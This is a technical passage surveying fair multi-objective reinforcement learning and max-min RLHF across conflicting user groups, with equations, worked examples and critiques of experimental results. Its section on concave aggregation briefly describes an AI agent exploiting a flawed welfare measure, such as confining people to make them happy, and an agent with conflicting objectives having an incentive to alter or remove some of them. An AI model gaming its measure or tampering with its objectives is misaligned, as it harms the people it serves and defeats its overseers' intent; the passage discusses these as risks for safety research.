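Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, turn this procedure into an extended Bellman equation. Let R be the vector of discounted rewards collected so far, T the length of the run and t the number of steps left. With the minimum as the welfare function, the equation is

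V(s, R, 0) = min_k R_k

V(s, R, t) = max_a Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) · V(s', R + γ^(T−t) r(s, a), t − 1)

The first line gives the score of a finished run. The second maximises, over actions, the average score across the possible next states, after adding the new reward to the totals. No reward appears outside V, because the run is scored only at the end. The agent doesn't need the rest of its history, because two histories with the same state, totals and number of steps left have the same possible futures and final scores.

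### An earlier step: Welfare Q-learning

Before this equation, Fan and colleagues had proposed Welfare Q-learning, a method that takes less computation. The agent uses its past rewards to choose actions but not to update its estimates. A table stores a vector Q(s, a) of estimated future returns for each state and action. After c steps, the agent takes the action with the highest welfare of R + γ^c Q(s, a). It then moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s', a*), where a* is the action with the highest welfare of estimated future returns alone.

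In the running example with γ = 0.9 and the minimum as the welfare function, exact updates starting from zero lead to estimates of (12, 9) for a1, (9, 12) for a2 and (10, 10) for a3. The agent therefore takes a3 at every step and scores 10, although 15 is possible. If it takes a1 first while exploring, it corrects most of the imbalance with a2 and then takes a3 for the next ten steps. It makes further corrections after that, but its final score stays below 12.5. The memory therefore helps the agent repair an existing imbalance, but when the totals are level, the agent doesn't create an imbalance to repair later.

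Fan and colleagues present a proof that the estimates converge for any welfare function. The proof relies on the update being a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different tables of estimates closer together. The update isn't a contraction here, because a small change in the estimates can change which action looks best, and the two actions' return vectors may be far apart. Suppose the estimates start at the returns from taking each action once and then alternating a2, a1, a2 and so on. Exact updates then switch forever between two tables, one where the best-looking vector is (15.8, 14.2) and one where it is (14.2, 15.8).

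The method still did well in the experiments, which used Nash welfare. In a taxi simulation and a resource-gathering task, it achieved higher Nash welfare than the best fixed weights, a rotation between single-user policies, and its own table used without memory. Learning slowed as the number of users grew.

### Reward-aware value iteration

The extended Bellman equation is exact, but the number of possible totals can be enormous. In the running example without discounting, 20 steps can produce only 231 different pairs of totals, because the order of the actions doesn't matter. With γ = 0.9, the order matters, and each of the 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) possible sequences gives a different pair.

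To deal with this, Peng and colleagues' algorithm, reward-aware value iteration (RAVI), rounds each total down to a multiple of a small number α after every step and solves the equation on the resulting grid. In the 20-step example, α = 0.1 leaves at most about 70,000 pairs. Rounding loses less than 0.1 per objective at each step, so the final minimum is off by less than 2, compared with a best possible value of about 13. With α = 0.01, the error is below 0.2, but the number of pairs rises to about 7 million. Ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many grid points with two objectives and a thousand times as many with three.

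The guarantee assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities, that runs have a fixed length, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state and action. The welfare function must also be uniformly continuous. This means that for every tolerance ε there is a distance δ such that any two return vectors closer than δ differ in welfare by less than ε, where the distance is the sum of the differences between their entries. Peng and colleagues prove that, with α = δ/(TK), the policy's expected welfare is within ε of the best possible. The running time is of the order of

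|S|² |A| (K T²/δ)^K,

where |S| is the number of states.

The minimum meets the continuity condition with δ = ε, because the smallest entry of a vector can't change by more than the largest change in any entry. The grid can be coarser than the theorem requires. Rounding changes each total by less than Tα, so the minimum also changes by less than Tα, and α = ε/T is enough. For a run of 100 steps and a tolerance of 1, the grid still has about 10,000 values per objective, or 100 million pairs for every state.

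Peng and colleagues add an exploration stage for unknown environments. The agent tries the least-tested action in each state until it has reliable statistics, and periodically runs RAVI on the part of the environment it knows. The number of steps needed is polynomial in the number of states and actions but exponential in the number of objectives. The experiments tested only RAVI itself, in a known environment.

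### The taxi experiments

In the main test, a taxi drives on a 15-by-15 grid for 100 steps and can carry one passenger at a time. Passengers wait in two to five queues, each with its own pick-up and drop-off point, and each queue is an objective. Peng and colleagues compared RAVI with Welfare Q-learning and with two policies that serve the queues in turn for equal time. One of these policies learned how to serve each queue by trial and error, and the other computed it from the known environment. The table shows the average minimum over ten runs of each method.

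| Queues | RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Turns, learned | Turns, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 3.48 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 2.03 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

RAVI was clearly best with four or five queues. But with two queues it did worse than both simple rotations, which should be impossible for a near-optimal method.

In the same experiments, Peng and colleagues also ran RAVI with a smooth stand-in for the minimum, a generalised mean with exponent −10. With two queues, it scored 5.279 in every run, which is the score for totals of 5 and 6. A minimum of 5 was therefore apparently achievable, which confirms that something went wrong when RAVI maximised the minimum directly and reached only 3. With three queues, the stand-in's score of 3.115 matches totals of 3, 3 and 4, so its minimum was 3, compared with 2 from direct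 maximisation. With four and five queues, the stand-in did worse than direct maximisation, and its scores imply a minimum of only 1.

The experiments used α = 1, which is much coarser than the guarantee requires. Rounding may not explain these scores, though, since it loses nothing if every delivery's reward is a whole number. Either way, the scores shouldn't be taken as the best that a policy with memory can do. A designer can guard against such failures by testing the algorithm on a problem small enough to solve by hand, such as the two-step problem above.

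All grid points with the same number of steps left can be solved at the same time, which makes the formula easier to compute than it looks. A graphics processor ran the algorithm about 560 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

### Predicting whole distributions

A table of values for every state and every total is impractical when states are camera images or continuous measurements. MO-CDQN, which Chouaki and colleagues published in 2026, uses a neural network instead. The network predicts a joint probability distribution over return vectors, because the average returns that ordinary DQN predicts aren't enough to compute an expected minimum. The network assigns a probability to each point of a fixed grid, with one dimension per objective.

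To choose an action, the agent

1. predicts the distribution of future returns for each action,
2. adds the rewards it has already collected to every grid point,
3. takes the minimum at each point and averages these minimums using the predicted probabilities,
4. picks an action at random, favouring those with higher averages.

In Vamplew and Foale's example, an agent that has collected (4,0) would add this to the predicted returns of its two actions, (4,0) and (0,4). The totals would be (8,0) and (4,4), with minimums of 0 and 4, so the agent would favour the second action.

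To learn from a step with reward r, the algorithm takes the predicted distribution for the best next action, multiplies its points by γ and adds r. The shifted points usually fall between grid points, so it divides each one's probability among the neighbouring grid points. It then trains the network to predict this new distribution.

Chouaki and colleagues claim that the result is optimal if γL is below 1. Here L is the most that welfare can change when the return vector moves by a distance of 1, measured as in RAVI's guarantee. For the minimum, L = 1, so the condition seems to hold for any γ below 1. But the update they analyse has a flaw like the one in Welfare Q-learning. When it picks the best next action, it counts the latest reward but none of the earlier ones.

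This can make the guarantee fail. Suppose an agent can take a reward of (2,2) and end the run, or take (4,0) and continue. If it continues, it gets nothing at the second step and then chooses between (0,4) and (1,1). With γ = 0.9, the best plan is to continue and choose (0,4), which returns (4, 3.24). But the only earlier reward that the update counts at the final choice is the zero from the second step, so it assumes that the agent will choose (1,1). It therefore predicts a return of (4.81, 0.81) for continuing, and the agent takes (2,2) instead. An update that counted all earlier rewards would fix this example, but a network that predicts from the state alone would still have to average over histories that require different actions.

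The experiments are more favourable than the theory. One test used the plain minimum on a two-objective version of Fruit Tree Navigation, where the agent walks down a branching tree and receives a reward vector at the end. After 100,000 training steps each, MO-CDQN reached a median minimum of 4.11, compared with 3.07 for EUPG and 2.04 for MOCAC, two earlier algorithms that adjust action probabilities directly. However, the agent receives no reward before the last step, so this test doesn't show whether MO-CDQN uses its memory well.

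Fishwood is more informative. It is highly random, and its score is the smaller of the first total and half the second, rounded down. MO-CDQN found a good policy in fewer than 100,000 steps, while MOCAC needed more than 200,000 to get similar returns. Even if the guarantee were correct, it wouldn't have covered this case, because rounding makes the score jump.

Chouaki and colleagues also trained five agents together, each with a different welfare function. Each agent learned from the steps taken by all five. For the same total number of steps, this raised the median minimum in Fruit Tree Navigation from 4.11 to 4.81. They suggest that more varied experience helps an agent escape poor policies.

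### Learning from recorded data

Another approach is to keep the learning algorithm unchanged and, as in QFair, reward the agent for the increase in welfare at each step. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) does this with the running totals of the rewards and the time included in the state. It learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, which is useful when trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. Only the running totals at each step have to be added to the recordings.

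In the Fair-Taxi simulation, a taxi serves two groups of passengers. The policy trained for expected welfare served both groups in every one of 100 runs. The policy trained for the welfare of expected returns served only one group in each run and balanced them only across runs. At one point in a run, when the taxi had already served the first group three times, the expected-welfare policy switched to the second group, while the other policy continued with the first.

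Kim and colleagues also combine the two criteria by applying one welfare function to each run and another to the averages. As they shifted the emphasis from single runs to averages, one-sided runs gradually became more common. A designer can therefore trade some balance within runs for higher average returns.

The minimum would probably be harder to learn than the smooth welfare functions used in these tests, because the agent would get no signal until every objective had received some reward, as with min-DQN in the Four-Room test. That signal would still arrive earlier than a single score at the end of the run.

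### Changing the weights during a run

In a long run, the agent can follow an ordinary policy for a weighted sum of the rewards, check the totals from time to time, and change the weights, so it may not need a separate plan for every possible total. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning with Vectorial Feedback and Complex Objectives* (Cheung, 2019) develops a method of this kind for an agent that must learn about its environment during the run. The method maximises a function of the average reward vector, and its shortfall per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

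The method uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly replaces a curved function with its slope at the current point. Here, the slope measures how much welfare would rise if each objective's average rose slightly, and these values become the new weights. For the minimum, all the weight goes to the objective with the lowest total. In the running example, the resulting policy always serves the objective that is behind and reaches the optimum of 15.

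Always serving the objective that is behind doesn't work for every set of rewards. If a3 gave (2,2), this rule would still switch between a1 and a2, averaging 1.5 per objective, when a3 would give 2. A soft minimum fixes this because it weights the objectives almost equally when their totals are close. With equal weights, a3 has a weighted reward of 2 and the other actions have 1.5.

Changing the weights too often can also reduce the returns. Suppose the agent works at one of two depots, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step for a different objective, and moving between them takes a step. If the agent moves after every unit of work, it collects (25, 25) in 100 steps. If it moves only once, halfway through, it collects (50, 49). Cheung's method therefore waits before changing the weights. A stationary policy can't time its moves like this because it can only leave a depot with a fixed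 probability at each step, so it either moves too often or risks staying too long.

Changing weights during a run works only if the agent can make up for earlier imbalances. In the example by Roijers and colleagues, the first action sends the agent to a state it can never leave, so no later change of weights can help. The agent also needs a good policy for each new set of weights, which may require solving a full reinforcement learning problem each time.

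### The price of keeping track

Much of the computation is due to the number of objectives, because RAVI's grid and the grid on which MO-CDQN predicts returns both have one dimension per objective. With 21 values per objective, the MO-CDQN network needs 441 probabilities per action for two objectives and 9,261 for three. For the traffic test with 16 lanes, it would need more than 10^21. In a test with three objectives, Chouaki and colleagues reduced the grid to five values per objective.

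Adding the same amount to every total raises the minimum by that amount without changing which action is best. The agent therefore needs to store only the differences between totals, which removes one dimension from RAVI's grid. With two objectives, it needs to store only one number, which is how far the first total is ahead of or behind the second.

Maximising the expected minimum can be hard even when the agent needs no memory. Suppose items of different value arrive one at a time in a known order, and the agent gives each to one of two users. Every item is a separate state, so a stationary policy can describe any allocation. The minimum can reach half the total value only if the items can be split into two piles of equal value. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Fan and colleagues use a similar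 argument to prove that even approximating the best expected Nash welfare to within a certain factor is NP-hard. A linear programme can efficiently find the policy that maximises the minimum of expected returns, because a policy can give each user half of every item on average.

Memory also increases the amount of experience an agent needs, since the same state with different totals counts as a different situation. The totals don't affect how the environment behaves, so the algorithm can reduce the experience needed by reusing each recorded step with many values of R.

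Finally, the agent has to observe its rewards after training, even if it no longer learns. Vamplew and Foale point out that this can be a serious problem for robots, because engineers may use motion-capture systems or thermal cameras to calculate rewards in the laboratory and then deploy the robot without that equipment. A policy that depends on past rewards would then stop working, though an ordinary policy would not.

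A model that predicts rewards from states and actions can replace the missing measurements, but only if the designer trains the agent with those predictions. Suppose we add a safe option that always leads to (3,3) to Vamplew and Foale's example. An agent that can see its rewards should take the risky option and correct the imbalance, for a minimum of 4. If it follows the same policy with predicted rewards, the model predicts the average, (2,2), after the risky step. The agent can't tell which objective is behind, so its expected minimum falls to 2. An agent trained with the predicted rewards from the start would learn to take the safe option and get a minimum of 3.

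## Max-min training of language models on conflicting preferences

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the state and the words of the answer as actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

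People often disagree about which answer is better. For example, some want a short reply and others want a full explanation. A designer can treat each group of people as one objective by fitting a separate reward model to it, and then train the language model to raise the score of the worst-served group.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with an argument against using one reward model for everyone. Reward models usually assume that a person prefers answer y to answer y' with probability

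1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y')))),

where r is the reward. If the comparisons from all groups go into one model, it learns an average preference weighted by group size. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer B just as often. In the pooled data, A wins 74% of the time. This is 16 percentage points away from the majority's preference and 64 away from the minority's, and training on it favours A.

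Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the parameters of the pooled reward model differ from those of a group's own model by at least ε(1 − η)/(4D), where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of other groups, and D limits the size of the model's features. They derive a similar bound for the trained language model, so small groups with unusual preferences fare worst.

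This impossibility result is narrower than its name suggests. It compares a shared language model with one trained for a single group, and no shared model, including a max-min one, can match that for every group if the groups disagree. The result also doesn't rule out training on a single reward, such as a weighted sum of the group rewards. With the right weights, the max-min policy is the only one that maximises this sum minus the penalty for moving away from the original model, because the penalty breaks ties as the entropy bonus does. *MPO* (2025), a method for mixing models trained on different preferences, uses the same connection between max-min and weighted sums. Pooling the preferences is a problem because it lets group sizes determine the balance between groups.

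*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) adds that the harm can build up when a reward model guides an agent through many steps, because the same minority may lose at each step. In a controlled test, learning separate rewards narrowed the gap between groups. Separate rewards can also be used with objectives other than max-min. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single policy maximises the average reward over types of user. Even this may require knowing each rater's type, which is often unknown.

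MaxMin-RLHF can infer the groups from the comparisons. The designer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the model that best predicts all of that rater's choices, refits each model to its assigned raters, and repeats. It then trains the language model to maximise

min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_u is group u's reward for answer y to prompt x. The last term is the penalty for moving away from the original model π_ref. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise it.

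In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When two groups had equal numbers of raters, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy on the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The inference step sorted 60 simulated users into the correct groups after four rounds, although real people are unlikely to divide so neatly.

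The table shows, for each group in three pairs, how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when judging by that group's preferences.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

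The max-min reward models were apparently trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so the middle row is the fairest comparison. Max-min raised the second group's win rate by 8, 2 and 3 points over that row. These gains are suggestive at best, because the test had only 50 prompts and each win rate therefore has a standard error of about 7 points.

### Where to take the minimum

Suppose a model receives two equally likely prompts. For each prompt, it can give an answer worth (1,0) to the two groups, one worth (0,1), or a compromise worth (0.4,0.4). If we ignore the penalty, three policies score as follows.

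| Policy | Minimum over averages across prompts | Minimum within each prompt | Minimum within each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve group 1 on one prompt and group 2 on the other | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin between (1,0) and (0,1) on every prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always give the compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If one prompt and its answer count as a run, the first column of scores is the minimum of expected returns and the last is the expected minimum. The middle column averages each group's reward over the possible answers to a prompt, takes the minimum across groups, and then averages that minimum over prompts. By Jensen's inequality, a policy's score never rises from left to right.

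Serving one group per prompt may be fair if everyone asks both questions. But a member of group 2 who asks only the question that favours group 1 gets nothing. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes a similar point about measures of diversity in a model's answers, since no individual user sees the distribution of answers across prompts.

For language models, the expected minimum can be the easier criterion to optimise. The reward model usually scores only the finished answer, so a designer can use the lowest group score for that answer as the single reward in an ordinary algorithm. The language model doesn't need to keep track of earlier rewards because there are none. It would need to do so in a conversation where raters score every reply and the minimum is taken over each group's total.

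### Methods since MaxMin-RLHF

Several later methods also average rewards across prompts before taking the minimum. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) keeps the MaxMin-RLHF objective but changes how the reward models learn. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min over expected rewards as the limiting case of a family of rules. It also lets each group combine several objectives in its own way and looks for a policy whose expected rewards come as close as possible to satisfying every group.

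Group-robust direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the survey *RLHF* (2025) describes, has no separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on raters' comparisons, with a loss that is high when the model's ranking of two responses differs from the rater's. The group-robust version averages this loss over each group's comparisons, and an adversary shifts weight to the group with the highest average.

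*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) takes the minimum **within each prompt**. Its method, RMOD, leaves the language model unchanged and chooses between continuations as the model generates text. It samples 16 continuations of, say, 16 tokens (words or parts of words), and predicts each objective's final reward for each continuation. It then finds the weights on the objectives that make the best achievable weighted score lowest, and keeps the continuation with the highest score under those weights.

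The evaluation, however, uses the minimum within each answer, counting a win when the lowest reward for RMOD's answer is higher than that for the original model's answer. The two criteria favor different answers in the two-prompt example. If each continuation is a complete answer and both one-sided answers are equally likely, RMOD weights the rewards equally. A one-sided answer then scores 0.5 and the compromise 0.4, so RMOD picks a one-sided answer, whose lowest reward is 0.

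In a test on helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4o as judge, RMOD won 59.1% of comparisons by this measure, and the same procedure with fixed equal weights won 57.6%. The difference is small, since each figure would have a standard error of about 1.5 points with the 1,024 prompts the paper uses for this dataset. RMOD took only about 4% longer than the version with equal weights, but both need far more computation than generating a single answer.

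In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) train on the minimum group score **within each answer** and compare this with other ways of combining the scores. Their model ranks the possible answers to survey questions, and each country counts as a group. Each group scores the ranking with its own preference model and sends only the score to a central server, so its data stay private. The table shows the results when both training and evaluation used a score that rewards putting options in the right position.

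| Rule used in training | Average over countries | Lowest country average |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Training on the minimum gave the worst-served country the lowest score of the four. This may be partly because training used the minimum for each answer, while the last column uses averages over questions. In the two-prompt example, a model that learns the compromise would also look worse on the second measure. But the differences are small, and even training on the best-served country's score did no worse. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these survey data may make it relatively easy to satisfy every group.

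Their adaptive rule combines the scores for each answer with weights that depend on how well each group has done so far. It takes a plain average when the scores are similar. Since the weights come from past performance, the rule resembles max-min over averages more than a minimum within each answer. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the worst-group score, but the results table lists it as the average over all groups. *APPA* (2026) also trains with an adaptive rule and reports the minimum over group averages rather than over individual questions.

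### The safety case for concave aggregation

Some AI safety researchers support similar scoring rules as a protection against Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent that maximises one imperfect measure of human welfare may find a way to score highly that nobody wanted. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert propose giving the agent several objectives, such as happiness, autonomy and fairness, so that each one limits what it can do in pursuit of the others. For example, an agent that made people happy by confining them would score poorly on autonomy.

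Adding up the objectives would give little protection, because a huge gain on one could outweigh any loss on another. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert therefore favour a concave function, which counts losses more heavily than gains. One that they developed scores each objective x as

ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise,

and then adds up the scores. Suppose exploiting a flaw gives values of (100, −5) and behaving as intended gives (5, 5). The plain sums are 95 and 10, which favours the exploit. The transformed sums are about −143 and 3.6, which favours the intended behaviour. Strict max-min would also choose the intended behaviour, but this "soft maximin" still responds to gains on objectives that are doing well.

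Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested the function in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to balance food, drink and gold, and collecting gold used up the other two. When gold was most valuable, the agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 under a stricter function that almost ignores gains. It ended up with slightly less food and drink than under the stricter function. The experiments showed that the function can balance objectives but did not test whether it prevents an agent from exploiting a flawed measure.

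The protection also works only if the harm lowers the score on another objective. If the exploit scored (100, 5), both soft maximin and the plain sum would favour it. Reward models trained on similar data may well fail to penalise the same harms.

Smith and colleagues also write in their essay that more objectives may make an agent's behaviour harder to predict, and that an agent with conflicting objectives may have an incentive to change or remove some of them. An agent with many objectives and a very cautious rule might never act, although they suggest it could then ask a person for help. For a language model, the equivalent of not acting might be a bland answer or a refusal. They also see no settled way to put the objectives on suitable scales, which is especially difficult when the rewards come from comparisons.

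### Comparing rewards across groups

The formula for preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't determine which version of the rewards is right, but the max-min answer can depend on it. If two answers are worth (3,1) and (2,2) to groups 1 and 2, max-min picks the second. Adding 5 to group 2's rewards turns these into (3,6) and (2,7), and max-min picks the first.

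Mukherjee and colleagues overlook this in a lemma about which group is worst off. For each group, they consider the policy that would be best for that group alone, including the penalty. They claim that the worst-off group is the one whose policy is the most random, which is roughly the group with the flattest rewards. But adding a constant to a group's rewards changes its average without changing that policy, so the lemma needs a further condition that fixes each group's zero point.

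One reply is to set the zero point by convention. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this for a single reward model. Some algorithms subtract the average reward of a sample of answers, and others assign a fixed value to a reference answer such as "I don't know".

Either an average reward or the reward for answering "I don't know" can work as the zero point for several groups, but the choice affects which group counts as worst off. Subtracting each group's average under the current model makes every group's average zero, so none is the lowest. Subtracting the average under the original model avoids this. Max-min then raises the smallest improvement, even if the original model already served one group much better than another. Using "I don't know" as the zero point assumes that this answer is equally bad for every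 group.

The scale of the rewards is also a problem, because it depends on how consistently people choose. A reward difference of 1 means raters pick the better answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 0.1 means 52.5%. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to group 1 and 1 to group 2, and another is worth 0.2 to group 1 and 2 to group 2. Max-min picks the first. If group 2's raters answered more erratically, its rewards might shrink tenfold, to 0.1 and 0.2. Max-min would then pick the second answer, even though group 2 would still rank the two answers the same way.

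Group-robust DPO avoids the zero-point problem because its loss depends only on differences in reward, but noise still affects it. Even a model that predicts the exact choice probabilities has an average loss of 0.67 on a group that picks its preferred answer 60% of the time, and 0.33 on one that does so 90% of the time. The adversary therefore tends to put more weight on the noisier group, even when the model has nothing left to learn from it. A designer could instead compare each group's loss with the lowest loss achieved by a model trained only on that group. This removes most of the effect of noise, but requires training a separate model for every group.

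Inconsistent choices may also mean that a group doesn't care much about the difference between the options, in which case small rewards are appropriate. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that preference datasets don't directly record how strong a preference is. It treats strength as varying between comparisons and gives less weight to ambiguous or weak preferences. This could stop a noisy group from dominating, but it could also reduce the influence of people who care a lot but were given confusing instructions.

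### Small groups and faulty reward models

Max-min ignores group size. If two options are worth (1, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) to groups 1 and 2, it picks the second even when group 2 is 1% of the population. Whether that is right is a question of values, and generalized Gini weights offer a milder alternative. The result also depends on how the designer draws the groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that max-min methods usually need stable groups, while real preferences shift. Very fine groups leave little data for each, and coarse ones can hide internal disagreements.

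A small group can also do poorly under max-min, because its reward model has few comparisons to learn from. Mukherjee and colleagues found that with MaxMin-RLHF, the minority did nearly as well as the majority only once its share reached about 20%. In their own method, all groups share a layer of the reward model that represents common traits, and only the weight on each trait is learned separately for each group. The table shows the minority's average score in two tests, writing film reviews and solving maths problems.

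| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: shared layer | Maths: MaxMin-RLHF | Maths: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the true rewards, max-min training reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, so errors in the reward models reduced performance under both methods. Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In maths, it did worse when the minority was 15% or more, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared layer limited what its reward model could express.

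Another remedy is to collect more comparisons from small groups. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited feedback budget. It proves that maximising average utility can leave one group with almost nothing, even when the budget could meet every group's minimum requirement. Weighting the groups suitably can fix this.

More data won't remove every error in a reward model. Yang (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective did not solve the problem.

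The minimum amplifies some of these errors. With ten groups, an error of 1 in one group's reward changes the average by 0.1, but it can change the minimum by the full 1. Random errors also make the lowest score look worse than it is. If ten groups all have a true score of 1 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest estimate averages about 0.23. Training then concentrates on whichever group has the lowest estimate.

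Overestimating one group's reward, even by 100, hardly changes the minimum as long as another group has a low score, so max-min can resist an exploit that inflates a single reward. But if the overestimated group is really the worst off, the algorithm stops optimizing for that group.

Mukherjee and colleagues subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which steers the language model away from kinds of answers rare in the comparisons. The penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group counts as worst off. A larger penalty for groups with less data would make those groups look worse off and give them even more influence. Gini weights limit the effect of reward errors more directly. If each group's weight is half that of the next worse-off group, an error of 1 in the lowest group's reward changes the score by only about 0.5.

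## Checking whether a trained policy is fair in the intended sense

The designer has to test the finished policy separately, because a rising score during training doesn't show that the policy is fair. The score may measure a substitute objective, and it often averages over earlier policies. One set of test runs is enough to check both the minimum of expected returns and the expected minimum.

### What to record and report

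The designer first turns off learning and any extra randomness that the algorithm added for exploration, but keeps the policy's own randomness. If the agent remembers past rewards, the designer resets its totals to zero before each run. The designer then runs the policy many times from the starting states that will occur in use and records the whole return vector of each run, using the same discount factor as the objective.

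The report should give, from the same runs:

- each objective's mean return and its standard error
- the lowest of these means, which estimates the minimum of expected returns
- the mean of each run's lowest return, which estimates the expected minimum
- the spread between the objectives' means, and the average spread within a run.

The mean of the minima can't exceed the lowest mean if both come from the same runs. If it does, the code has a mistake, such as different discounting in the two calculations.

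If the lowest mean return and the mean of the per-run minimum returns are both high, the policy is fair in both senses. If the first is high but the second is low, different rewards have low returns in different runs, as when a policy tosses one coin and gets returns of (30,0) or (0,30). To check whether the policy's randomness contributes, the designer can repeat a run with the same random events in the environment but new random choices by the policy. If a different reward now has the lowest return, the policy's randomness is at least partly responsible, and a better policy may avoid the problem. If the same reward is still lowest, the cause may be bad luck in the environment that no policy can offset.

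If both numbers are low, the separate means show whether one objective is far behind or all of them are doing badly.

Averages can also hide rare failures. *FairTest* (2026), a method for testing systems of several learning agents, scores each run by Jain's index, the square of the sum of the returns divided by K times the sum of their squares. The index is 1 when all K returns are equal and 1/K when one party gets everything. A run fails if its index is at or below a chosen threshold. The method searches for failing runs, which is useful because a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs has about a 97% chance of not appearing in 32 ordinary runs. But the runs it finds are not a random sample, so a designer shouldn't include them in the averages. Jain's index also ignores the level of the returns, so (1,1) and (15,15) get the same score.

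### Why the lowest mean comes out too low

The expected minimum is easy to estimate by averaging the smallest return from each run. This estimate is unbiased for any number of runs.

The minimum of expected returns is harder to estimate because the lowest sample mean tends to fall below the lowest true mean. Suppose a traffic light gives four roads the same expected return, the roads' returns are independent with a standard deviation of 500, and the designer has 32 runs. Each road's sample mean has a standard error of 500/√32, or about 88. The lowest of four independent standard normal numbers averages −1.03, so the lowest sample mean has a bias of about −1.03 × 88 = −91. The bias would be about −156 with 16 objectives, and about −9 with four objectives and 3,200 runs.

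As van Hasselt explains in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013), the highest of several sample means has the opposite bias, and for many common distributions no estimator is free of bias in every case. He also cites a bound that holds for any true means. Applied to the minimum, it says that the bias is no larger than

√((K − 1)/K × the sum of the squared standard errors),

which is 153 for the four roads.

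The bias is largest when the true means are equal. With two roads and the same noise, it is −50 if the roads have equal means but only −1 if one road's mean is 250 lower. Max-min training tends to equalise the means, so this bias can make a max-min policy look worse relative to an unbalanced one.

The bias is also smaller when returns are positively correlated across objectives, and larger when they are negatively correlated. For the policy that tosses one coin per run, the lowest of the objectives' mean returns over 32 runs averages 12.9, although the true value is 15.

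### Correcting the estimate with fresh runs

The designer can use one batch of runs to find the objective with the lowest mean, then estimate that objective's mean from a second batch. This removes the downward bias because the noise that influenced the choice doesn't affect the second batch. But the first batch may pick an objective whose true mean isn't the lowest, which makes the new estimate of the minimum too high on average. This upward bias is zero only if the first batch always picks an objective with the lowest true mean, as it does when all the true means are equal.

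The true value thus lies between the average results of the two methods, but the fresh-run estimate isn't always closer to it. If the means of two roads differ by 94, with 32 runs per batch, the ordinary estimate is about 16 too low on average and the fresh-run estimate about 21 too high. Van Hasselt proves that the fresh-run estimate can have the larger bias. He also conjectures an upper limit on that estimate's bias and proves it for two variables. For the four roads, the limit would be 177.

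The estimate is also noisy because it uses a single objective's mean from a single batch. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes a simple improvement, swapping the roles of the batches and averaging the two results.

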